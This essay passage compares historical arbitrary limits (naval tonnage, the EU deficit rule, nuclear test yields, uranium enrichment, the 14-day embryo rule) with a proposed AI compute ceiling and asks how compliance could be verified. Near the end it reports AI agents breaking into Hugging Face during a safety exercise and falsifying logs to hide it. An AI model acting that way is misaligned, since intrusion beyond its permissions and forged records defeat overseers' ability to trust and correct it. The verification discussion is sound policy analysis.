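Governments had little reason to respond to an excess of 15 percent. The treaties contained no penalties. In 1933 American and British delegates who suspected Japan of cheating discussed how to check compliance, but they could not agree on how to punish a violator. An accuser might have had to reveal how it knew and face complaints about its own ships. The strongest response was to leave the treaty, which would have freed every other power from its limits as well.

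Overlooking the excess was also fairly safe, because a 41,000-ton battleship was only somewhat better than a 35,000-ton one. The same tolerance would be riskier with a compute ceiling, since a training run 15 percent over it might cross the true threshold of danger.

### Japan leaves

Japan resented its lower ratio and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which therefore ended for everyone on 31 December 1936. Maurer traces Japan's shift to its conflict with Chinese nationalism and to the Great Depression, which together pushed its politics towards the military. On 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of a second naval conference in London. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders took this calmly because they were convinced they could win any naval race with Japan.

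Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March that dropped the ratios and limited only size. Battleships could still displace up to 35,000 tons, but their guns were limited to 14 inches and new cruisers to 8,000 tons. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty did not accept it by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit rose. Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them to avoid delaying the ships.

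The treaty also had an *escalator clause*, which let the parties exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so first. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and in June the three powers raised their limit to 45,000. Japan had begun the Yamato in November 1937. It would displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns, which Japan officially described as 16-inch. The three powers did not know the ship's planned size when they raised their limit.

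An escalator clause makes sense for battleships because each navy feared the other side's ships and could restore the balance by building larger ones. If a rival broke a compute ceiling, raising the ceiling for everyone would bring all parties closer to the true threshold of danger. The treaties' ship ratios do not transfer well to AI either. A Japanese fleet three-fifths the size of the American one was less of a threat to the United States, but a developer with three-fifths of its rival's compute could still lose control of a model.

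### Did the numbers restrain the powers?

Maurer describes and rejects Bruce Berkowitz's argument that the Washington Treaty may have been irrelevant because voters and legislators would not have paid for a naval arms race anyway. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) agrees that Hughes faced a public and a Congress that would not support a vigorous build-up.

Maurer replies that an agreement was far from certain. Britain had tried and failed twice in 1919 to reach one with the United States. Many who came to Washington expected a deal that let everyone keep building at a slower pace. President Harding told a friendly journalist that the United States would race if the others refused his terms. Maurer's evidence is convincing on the shape of the deal. Three governments that wanted to save money could have agreed on much larger fleets, and Hughes's opening offer gave them a specific place to stop.

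It is less clear that the ship limits themselves kept the powers compliant afterwards. *Sunken Treaties* (Goldman, 1994) distinguishes arms control that also settles political conflicts from arms control that deals only with weapons. The Washington agreements belong to the first kind. Alongside the ship limits, the powers replaced the British-Japanese alliance that had worried the Americans, and promised to respect China's territory. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (Teaching American History, 1922) describes easing tension in the Far East as the step that would make arms limits possible.

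The later record mostly supports this view. The same kind of limit lasted through the 1920s, when Japan's leaders wanted good relations with the West, and collapsed in the 1930s, when its military wanted to expand. But even though Britain and the United States were on good terms in 1927, they could not agree on cruiser limits because they needed different ships.

Historians disagree more about whether the limits did harm. Corelli Barnett called the conference one of the major catastrophes of English history because he thought Britain would have been safer with more ships and its Japanese alliance. Ernest May's foreword to the Goldstein and Maurer volume cites Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) among the works that drew warnings from the episode, including one against relying on public opinion to restrain a rival government as it restrains a democracy. Naval Gazing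 (2019) acknowledges extensive cheating but considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the naval historian John Jordan does not think they were disastrous for any of the countries.

Maurer believes that the limits could have served as a warning in the 1930s. When Japan, Germany and Italy exceeded them, Britain and the United States could have used the breach to win public support for building more ships than those countries. He calls their decision to try to preserve the system a serious strategic blunder. Japan had given notice of withdrawal almost three years before it began building the Yamato, and Britain and the United States spent part of that time negotiating a lower limit on gun size.

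## Did the 3 percent deficit rule hold?

The members of the European Union (EU) agreed in a treaty that a government's *deficit*, the amount by which its spending exceeds its income in a year, should not be larger than 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in that year. They told the European Commission, the EU's executive, to monitor deficits. Unlike the naval powers, they also gave themselves the power to fine members that kept exceeding the limit.

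Countries that share a currency have a reason to limit one another's borrowing. A government that borrows heavily gets all the benefit of the extra spending, but its partners bear some of the cost if it needs a rescue. Nobody knows in advance how much debt is too much, because lenders can stay calm for years and then lose confidence within weeks.

### A number devised in under an hour

The limit dates from 1981, eleven years before the treaty, when the new French president, François Mitterrand, wanted a simple rule to quote to ministers who asked for money. Guy Abeille, a young official in the finance ministry's budget department, came up with 3 percent. CounterPunch's *How Europe's Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014) translates what he told a French newspaper some thirty years later: "We dreamt up this figure of 3% in less than an hour". He said there was no theory behind it. The deficit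 was about 2.6 percent and growing, so the government would have broken a 2 percent limit immediately. Abeille also liked the number three, which made him think of the Trinity.

French officials had set the 3 percent limit just above France's existing deficit, much as the Washington negotiators did with the size of battleships. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the euro, then applied the limit to every member and added a limit on total public debt of 60 percent of GDP, close to the members' average at the time. The economist Willem Buiter, in *Should We Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?*, called both values "arbitrary, without theoretical or practical foundation".

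Economists later defended the 3 percent deficit limit and the 60 percent debt limit with arithmetic. If a country with output of 100 and debt of 60 runs a deficit of 3, its debt rises to 63. If its output grows by 5 percent in money terms, say 3 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation, output reaches 105, and 63 is 60 percent of 105. In general, if a country keeps its deficit at the same share of output, its debt as a share of output moves towards the deficit share divided by the growth rate, which here is 3/5, or 60 percent.

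With growth of only 3 percent, the same country has a debt of 63 and an output of 103, so its debt is 61.2 percent of output. That share keeps rising towards 3/3, or 100 percent, and reaches 80 percent, halfway there, after about 23 years.

Growth has mostly been slower than 5 percent since the 1990s. Figures in Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026) imply growth of about 3.6 percent in 2025 for the twenty countries that used the euro that year. At that rate, permanent deficits of 3 percent lead towards a debt of about 84 percent of GDP. Their combined debt was already 87.7 percent. To keep matching the debt limit, the deficit limit would have had to fall as growth slowed, but governments left it at 3 percent.

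Staying inside both limits did not guarantee safety either. In 2007 Spain and Ireland had no significant deficits, and their debts were around 36 and 24 percent of GDP. Both needed rescue loans within five years, after property booms collapsed and brought down their banks.

### France and Germany in 2003

The rule worked best before countries adopted the euro, because only those that met the limits could join. Italy cut its deficit from nearly 7 percent of GDP in 1996 to 2.7 percent in 1997, helped by a one-off "tax for Europe" that it later partly refunded. Countries could not be removed from the euro once they had joined, so the members adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997 to enforce the limits after entry, largely because Germany insisted on it. Under the pact, a country that kept breaking the deficit limit would have to make a deposit of up to 0.5 percent of its GDP, which could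 become a fine.

Fines required a vote by the members' finance ministers, whose own governments might need leniency one day. By 2003 France and Germany were both running deficits of around 4 percent. In November the Commission asked the ministers to move both countries to the last stage before sanctions. Too few voted in favour, and the ministers instead suspended the procedures against them, despite opposition from Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland.

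The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension because ministers could not replace the treaty's procedure with one of their own. The court accepted, however, that a sanction could still fail for lack of the required majority. Neither country paid anything, and in 2005 the governments rewrote the pact. They kept the 3 percent limit but gave offenders more time, excused deficits in milder recessions and let the Commission weigh a longer list of circumstances. Barrett saw this weakness in threats that countries can renegotiate after a breach, and here the two largest offenders helped to negotiate the new terms.

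### Greece and the tighter rules

A government could also report a deficit within the limit when the true figure was above it. In 2004 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, raised its figure for Greece's 1999 deficit, on which the country had qualified for the euro, from 1.8 to 3.4 percent. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 percent rather than 3.7, and later revisions raised it above 15. Greece could soon no longer borrow at rates it could afford, and it needed rescue loans in 2010. Because each government counts its own deficit, outsiders who doubted Greece's accounts had lacked even the kind of evidence that British dockyard workers got from the Gorizia.

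The members then made fines harder to block. Under rules from 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. A euro country facing a fine now has to assemble that majority, whereas in 2003 France and Germany only had to prevent one. The governments also signed the Fiscal Compact, which took effect in 2013. According to AllThatStats' *European Fiscal Compact*, it kept the 3 percent limit and added a stricter one for the *structural deficit*, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions. That limit is 0.5 percent of GDP for countries with debts above 60 percent of GDP and up to 1 percent for the rest.

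The Commission could now be lenient, as ministers had been before. When Spain and Portugal failed to correct their deficits in 2016, it recommended fines of zero. That year a journalist asked its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why France had received so much leeway, and he said it was because it was France.

Governments set the limits aside from 2020 to 2023 so that they could spend more during the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed. New rules took effect on 30 April 2024, according to the *Compliance Tracker* of the European Fiscal Board, an independent advisory body. Each country now has a limit on the yearly growth of its *net expenditure*, which is roughly its spending minus interest payments and revenue from new taxes. This reform also kept the 3 percent limit, which has lasted partly because people are used to it and partly because it is in a treaty protocol that governments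 can replace only unanimously.

### Who faces a fine in late 2026

Since 2025 the limit has had a large exemption. A national escape clause lets a country spend up to an extra 1.5 percent of GDP on defence without breaking the rules, according to UNN's *The EU threatened Germany and France with sanctions over excessive budget deficits*. A country that used the whole allowance could in effect run a deficit of 4.5 percent. Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* reports that nineteen of the 27 members have activated the clause.

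Eurostat's October figures put the EU's combined deficit for 2025 at 3.1 percent of GDP. Eleven members had deficits of 3 percent or more, and twelve had debts above 60 percent. Ten members were under an *excessive deficit procedure*, the formal process for bringing a deficit back under the limit. On 24 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*, the Commission put eight of these procedures on hold and asked ministers to take the next step only against Bulgaria and Hungary.

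The table lists Eurostat's figures for 2025 alongside forecasts for 2026 reported in Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria*, Libero Quotidiano's *Ue, la Germania sfora sul deficit* and Mediafax's *Italia ar putea scăpa de procedura UE privind deficitul excesiv în 2027*.

| Country | Deficit, share of GDP | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 7.8% in 2025 | Procedure on hold |
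| Poland | 7.2% in 2025 | Procedure on hold |
| France | 5.1% in 2025 | Procedure on hold |
| Bulgaria | 5% forecast for 2026 | Commission recommends a fine |
| Germany | 4.1% forecast for 2026 | No procedure |
| Italy | 2.9% forecast for 2026 | Procedure on hold, may close in spring 2027 |

Under the new rules, a country can be far above the 3 percent line without facing a fine, provided it is approaching the line at the agreed speed. France, Poland and Romania were still far above 3 percent in June, when the European Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* credited all three with "effective action". Bulgaria faces a proposed fine, although its public debt was 29.9 percent of GDP at the end of 2025, against 115.7 percent in France. The Commission objects to Bulgaria's net expenditure, which it expects to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026,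 when the recommended maximum was 4.2 percent. Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, calls the fine unfair because other countries under procedure are failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026).

The Commission used its judgement in Germany's case. Germany's forecast deficit was 3.3 percent even after the defence allowance, and the Commission accepted that defence did not explain the whole excess. It still put off a decision until spring because it considered the unexplained part small and the forecast uncertain. An official added that Germany often borrows less than it plans. Favouritism towards large countries can't fully explain the outcome, since Lithuania escaped a procedure on the same day, and Poland and Romania have larger deficits than France. But Germany did benefit in both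 2003 and 2026 from the discretion of those applying the rule.

The proposed fine is also tiny. BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* reports that Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, put it at up to 0.02 percent of GDP, and that the finance ministers are due to decide on 11 December. That is about €25 million for an economy of roughly €125 billion. A deficit of 5 percent exceeds the limit by about €2.5 billion, a hundred times as much. *The excessive deficit procedure, here's how it works* (John, 2026) gives the maximum as 0.05 percent, still only a fortieth of the excess. In the two-player race described earlier, a penalty deterred a breach only if it was larger than the gain. Losing EU funds, which both Bulgaria and Hungary risk, would probably hurt far more than the fine.

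### Do deficits move towards the limit?

Larch, Malzubris and Santacroce (2023), in *Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules*, scored every member against the pact's four main rules for each year since 1998, ignoring legal exceptions. Governments met the numerical limits in slightly more than half of all cases. Reuter (2017), in *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, examined 51 national rules in twenty EU countries and found average compliance of around 50 percent.

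Such a record does not show that the rules were useless, because governments might have borrowed even more without them. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, tried to estimate how much more, using the budget balances of EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. Average deficits were only slightly lower where the 3 percent rule applied (2.7 percent of GDP) than where it did not (3 percent). But countries that adopted the rule also differed from the others in wealth, age structure and past borrowing. Caselli and Wingender therefore estimated how likely each country was to adopt the rule in a given year. To estimate what deficits would have been if nobody had adopted it, they gave more weight to the cases without the rule that most resembled adopters.

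By this method, the rule moved about a fifth of all cases into a band between a deficit of 4.3 percent and a surplus of 3.3 percent, 86 percent of them from larger deficits and 14 percent from larger surpluses. The average balance improved by 1.5 percent of GDP. Among large deficits, at the point where only one case in twenty was worse, deficits were 3.1 points smaller. Among large surpluses, surpluses were 1.2 points smaller, though Caselli and Wingender describe the effect on countries with surpluses as small and not statistically significant. They compare the limit to a magnet, which describes the result better than "bunching" does, because the band is 7.6 points wide and includes deficits well over the limit, whereas navies built their cruisers almost exactly to 10,000 tons.

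The method cannot fully separate the rule's effect from that of EU membership, because many countries adopted the rule in the year they joined. Only seven countries in the sample never adopted it, including Switzerland, Turkey and Iceland. The result still holds under several ways of weighting the comparison group.

Similar evidence comes from rules that governments set for themselves. Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, followed 23 rules in eleven EU countries from 1994 to 2012 and measured how far the restricted quantity was from its limit each year. Governments often broke the rules, but after a breach they tended to move back towards the limit. Reuter, Tkačevs and Vilerts (2018) found that strong rules made spending decisions steadier, whether or not a government complied in a particular year.

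Large states may be an exception. Caselli and Wingender cite a 2006 study by Jürgen von Hagen, which found that the Maastricht limits had not constrained the budgets of the EU's large members.

### Borrowing that the deficit leaves out

All these studies rely on figures that governments report, and a government can lower its reported deficit without borrowing less. In principle, debt grows each year by the amount of the deficit. Any difference between the rise in debt and the deficit is called a *stock-flow adjustment*. Many are legitimate, since a government that borrows to buy shares or make loans owns an asset in return. But if it borrows a billion euros to lend to a loss-making railway instead of paying a subsidy, its debt rises by a billion and its deficit stays the same, even if the railway never repays.

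Von Hagen and Wolff's *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (2006) found that the pact had led governments to hide deficits in this way, especially the part that recessions cause, which is the most painful to cut. *From Deficits to Debt and Back*, by Buti, Nogueira Martins and Turrini, describes the same temptation and adds that governments can use other adjustments to make their debt look smaller.

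Some tricks lowered the deficit directly. In 1997, the year used to decide which countries could adopt the euro, France took a one-off payment of 37.5 billion francs from France Télécom in return for taking over its staff's future pensions. The payment was worth nearly half a percent of GDP, and France reported a deficit of 3.0 percent.

According to Eurostat, the debt of the twenty euro countries rose by about €656 billion in 2025, but their deficits came to €476 billion. The remaining €180 billion, 1.1 percent of their GDP, was a stock-flow adjustment. We can't tell from one year's total how much of it, if any, was concealment. Still, the improvement of 1.5 percent of GDP that Caselli and Wingender estimate in reported deficits could overstate how much governments actually restrained their borrowing. Even honest accountants can disagree. Eurostat and Bulgaria are still discussing how to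 record some operations of the Bulgarian road agency, which currently add 0.6 percent of GDP to the country's 2025 deficit.

### Why the number still pulls

No country has ever paid a fine for its deficit, so fear of fines cannot explain much of the measured effect. Caselli and Wingender suggest that voters or lenders may treat 3 percent as a reference point and judge a government by which side of it the deficit falls on, though they did not test this. Italy seems to act as if they do. Its deficit of 3.1 percent for 2025 kept it in the procedure, and the forecast for 2026 is 2.9 percent. Mediafax reports that the finance minister has long wanted to leave the procedure and that leaving would help vindicate the government's budget policy before the 2027 election. After 2026, the Commission expects deficits of 3.5 and 3.2 percent, mostly because Italy will use the escape clause.

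Voters and lenders can judge whether a government is complying without needing a favour in return, whereas the finance ministers in 2003 did need one. Voters and lenders could do this because 3 percent is simple enough for a newspaper headline. Few of them follow the net expenditure paths that now decide whether a country is complying.

A limit that pulls deficits toward it, even when governments exceed it, is useful for public debt because the harm builds up gradually, and a deficit of 6 percent is better than one of 8. By the same standard, a compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would succeed if it led a developer to stop at 3 × 10^24 instead of 10^25, though 3 × 10^24 could already be past the point of danger.

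## How did arbitrary limits fare in nuclear testing, uranium enrichment and embryo research?

Governments soon pushed against the 3 percent deficit limit. The limits on nuclear testing, uranium enrichment and human embryo research could also easily have been set at other values. The testing limit came under pressure immediately, the uranium limit in waves, and the embryo limit only after three decades.

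### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

By 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons only underground, because a 1963 treaty had banned tests everywhere else. That March their foreign ministers, Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to seek a ban on tests above an unspecified size. Their delegations wrote a treaty within weeks but left the limit blank.

Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that Soviet agencies first wanted a quota of one or two tests above a megaton each, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. (A kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15.) The delegation dropped the idea because it would have needed strict monitoring that Moscow did not want, and because a treaty permitting megaton blasts would have looked bad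 abroad. Graves, who worked on the treaty for the American side, remembered a proposed limit of 50 kilotons, which the weapons laboratories considered a real obstacle to improving their designs.

One of Kissinger's former deputies told Timerbaev how the leaders reached the final figure. The US military wanted 600 kilotons, and Kissinger and Gromyko settled on 200. At the Moscow summit in July, Nixon asked for 150 instead, and Brezhnev accepted over Gromyko's objections. Timerbaev was not present but thought the account fairly reliable.

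No physical fact distinguishes the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons from one of 140 or 200, but there were practical reasons to choose a low figure. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly finished developing their largest warheads, and big explosions in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas, according to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, still considers the limit a real constraint, since the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above it between 1972 and 1976. The treaty also gave both sides time to finish, because the ban would not begin until 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing, according to the State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*.

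Neither side had ratified the treaty by then. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit in the meantime, and this arrangement lasted fourteen years. It did not include the exchange of data meant to help each side check the other. They had agreed to share data on the rock at their test sites and the yields of past explosions only when they ratified the treaty.

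Without those data, they had to judge yields from distant seismometers. Hard rock absorbs less of a blast than soft rock, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in hard rock. The Soviet site in Kazakhstan was mostly hard rock, and the Nevada site was softer. If a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to an explosion's seismic magnitude and hard rock adds 0.2, an analyst who ignored the rock would estimate a Soviet test of exactly 150 at about 280 kilotons.

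Reports that the Soviet Union was cheating reached American newspapers, mostly through leaks to conservative columnists. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) listed Soviet violations among its objections to the treaty. British seismologists corrected better for the rock and estimated lower yields, but experts took years to accept that the British figures were more accurate. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, and that the United States may have exceeded it by accident.

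Weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly, so the negotiators expected accidents and agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. This allowance mattered because the Americans decided to test at design yields up to the limit of 150 kilotons, as the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding* records. If yields came out too high as often as too low, about half of the tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons would have exceeded the limit.

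Technicians settled the problem by measuring explosions up close. In August 1988 Soviet scientists monitored a test in Nevada, and in September Americans monitored one in Kazakhstan. Each time, they used a cable in a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. By the end of 1992 both countries had stopped testing.

The restraint is impressive for an unratified treaty, but neither side gave up much. In terms of the repeated race, a large breach offered little gain because each side had the big warheads it wanted. The rival would also have noticed it at once, since each could detect a megaton test from thousands of kilometres away. A small breach was hard to detect, but a 170-kiloton test was not much more dangerous than a 150-kiloton one.

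### The 20 percent line in uranium

Uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction most easily, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share by removing the heavier uranium-238. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, classes uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 as low-enriched and the rest as highly enriched. Weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 percent.

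Those percentages make a country at 20 percent seem further from 90 percent than it is. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 20 percent, a plant has to remove about 965 of the other 993. To go on to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 27 more.

Engineers measure the effort as *separative work*. To split *F* kilograms of uranium into *P* kilograms of product and *W* of waste takes

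*P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), with V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)),

where *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies the formula to waste that keeps 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Where the figure matters | Share of the work towards 90 percent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit for Iran in the 2015 nuclear deal | 64% |
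| 20% | Boundary of highly enriched uranium | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stockpile | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

The 20 percent figure came from American export policy. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The government wanted to sell research reactors abroad without giving anyone the material for a bomb. Hafstad considered uranium enriched up to 10 percent safe in any quantity. For uranium between 10 and 20 percent, he estimated that a one-kiloton weapon needed 2/*C*^1.7 kilograms, where *C* is the share of uranium-235. The formula gives 31 kilograms at 20 percent and 2.3 at 93 percent. He therefore recommended that no country hold more than this amount, though he thought that building even one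 bomb from it would "require the utmost ingenuity".

Hafstad went above the safe 10 percent because a reactor using 20 percent enriched uranium needed only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than American reactors that ran on weapon-grade fuel. Customers then bought larger reactors than he had expected, typically holding 20 to 30 kilograms, so a second load of fuel could exceed the cap on quantity. In 1958 the United States abandoned the 20 percent limit as well to serve its own customers, becoming the first to ignore a limit it had set itself. By 1978 it had exported almost 18 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Fears about the spread of weapons brought 20 percent back as a goal for reactor fuel that year, but by then officials had forgotten the cap on quantity that had made the figure reasonably safe.

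Reactor designers have good reason to stay just below the 20 percent line, and many new designs use fuel enriched to almost that level. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) discusses an article by Ed Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, on whether such fuel could help a country acquire nuclear weapons.

### Iran at 20 and 60 percent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid a country to enrich uranium beyond 20 percent, and Iran's mission in Vienna repeated in November 2026 that nobody may invent a limit, according to ABNA's *Critique de la représentation iranienne à Vienne envers l'approche double de Grossi*. Other governments have still treated each increase as evidence of Iran's intentions. Power stations need only 3 to 5 percent, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, so higher levels need a separate explanation.

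Iran had a civilian reason to enrich uranium to almost 20 percent when it first did so in 2010, because a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes uses such fuel. Israel's government still saw a short cut to a bomb. In 2012 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a cartoon bomb at the United Nations, at the point where Iran would have enough 20 percent uranium for one weapon. Press reports put that amount at roughly 240 kilograms. Iran continued production but converted part of the uranium into material for reactor fuel, and its stock stayed under that amount.

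The 2015 deal lowered the limit to 3.67 percent, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021, just before Joe Biden took office, and Western officials mostly took this as pressure on him to lift sanctions. In April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, Iran went to 60 percent. This looked like retaliation, and it also looked more serious because Britain, France and Germany could see no credible civilian use for such material. The technical step was small, from about 90 to 98 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, but it alarmed governments because of what it suggested about Iran's intentions. Iran could still point out that it had stopped short of weapons grade, which is about 90 percent enrichment.

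By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so this stock, if enriched further, would be enough for about ten. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month and again in a war that began in February 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have not returned to any site bombed in 2025 and have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 strikes. Nobody outside Iran can now say where the stock is. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026.

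The United States and Iran are still arguing over which line to use. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft memorandum in June under which Iran would at least dilute its stock of enriched uranium, but fighting soon resumed. In November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) cited a report by the broadcaster Al Arabiya that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 percent. Twelve days later, Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* cited another Al Arabiya report that the talks had stalled because Washington wanted a written promise of no further enrichment. Both reports rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, the two candidate limits are zero enrichment and the 3.67 percent set by the last agreement, which are the ones Schelling would have expected.

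### Fourteen days

The 14-day rule forbids scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks after fertilisation. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise it on what to allow.

The committee's members could not agree on when an embryo acquires the moral standing of a person, and three of them opposed all research on embryos. The rest wanted a limit but differed on where to set it. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, and others preferred the end of implantation in the womb. An American advisory board had already recommended 14 days in 1979. The committee chose 14 days in its 1984 report, mainly because the *primitive streak*, a groove that marks the future body's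 axis, appears at about day 15. After that an embryo can rarely split into twins, so some people think an individual begins then.

A biological fact therefore suggested roughly where to draw the line, but did not show that research was acceptable before it and wrong after it. The committee argued that the public needed a precise decision. A rule against experimenting on "persons" would have reopened the moral dispute in every laboratory, whereas a scientist who rejected the committee's reasoning could still tell whether an embryo was past fourteen days, and so could an inspector. Britain made the limit law in 1990, with criminal penalties, and at least a dozen countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

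For decades the 14-day rule barely constrained researchers, because embryos in a dish died after about a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept them alive for 12 to 13 days, then ended the experiments to obey the rule. Researchers now had a reason to want more time, because the body's main tissues begin to form in the third week, and scientists know little about this period, in which many pregnancies fail.

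In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed its ban on growing human embryos beyond 14 days and set no new limit. It asked national academies and funders to lead public discussion, and said a special review could consider longer experiments case by case in countries where the public and the law supported them. The guidelines do not override the law, so British scientists still have to stop at day 14.

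Researchers have learned to build *embryo models* from stem cells. These resemble early embryos but do not begin with fertilisation, so nobody can count their age in the same way, and most laws written for embryos do not clearly cover them. In 2025 the ISSCR asked for oversight of all three-dimensional models and a defined end point for each experiment, and it prohibited growing them to the point where they might survive as a fetus. It again set no limit in days. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes a framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed for such research. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) reports that France is considering its rules on both embryos and models as it prepares its next bioethics law. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* is part of a review of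 the 14-day rule.

### When the limit starts to cost something

No laboratory could have broken the 14-day rule on embryo research in its first 32 years, so compliance in that period is poor evidence of how well the rule restrains people. Once laboratories came close to the limit, the profession's ban lasted five years. The British law has lasted longer, but a regulator and the courts enforce it, and rival states have no such bodies over them.

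The superpowers were already testing nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons when they signed the treaty that set that limit, so it restricted them from the start. It lasted because they chose it after losing most of their reasons to exceed it. The 20 percent line for uranium enrichment did not restrain the United States in 1958, when exports were at stake, or Iran in 2021, when it wanted leverage. The line still helped other governments learn of Iran's step while diplomacy was possible, but they did not agree on a response that made Iran reverse it.

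These limits, like the naval treaties, are evidence only about whether people obey a limit. MIRI's proposed ceiling is below the level of today's leading models, so developers would have to give something up as soon as it took effect. Governments would find it easier to agree to a ceiling far above today's largest training runs, but they could not tell from the years before anyone reached it whether developers would stop there.

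## Would competing companies and states keep an AI line?

In the repeated race described earlier, rivals kept to a line only if each would notice a breach quickly, gain little by committing one, and care enough about later rounds. How far these conditions hold for AI differs between companies, which are subject to a government, and states, which are not.

### Would a rival notice in time?

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity, so a developer can hardly assemble them in secret, though using them in secret is easier. At full speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips performs about 10^20 operations a second. It would reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and 10^26 in about twelve days. Even at a third of that speed, the smaller run could finish overnight. An inspector who only counts chips can therefore rule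 out a forbidden run at a small site, but at a large one somebody has to know what the chips were doing hour by hour.

Records of that work can be false even if nobody at the company lies. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

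Companies could let outsiders check whether they keep to an agreed line. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examining how it trains models as well as the finished models. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to assessment by METR. An evaluator who worked inside two companies could assure each that the other was keeping to a limit without revealing how either trains its models. Published figures that outsiders cannot check, such as OpenAI's perplexity scores, offer much less assurance.

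The problem is harder for states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals keep paying for weapons when both could save money by agreeing to have fewer. They argue that each side has to see enough of the other's forces to trust an agreement, but the same access can reveal how to defeat those forces. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection proves compliance without endangering the inspected side, and often no such level exists. They trace this difficulty in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arming between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Battleships were an exception because foreigners could count them from outside the shipyard.

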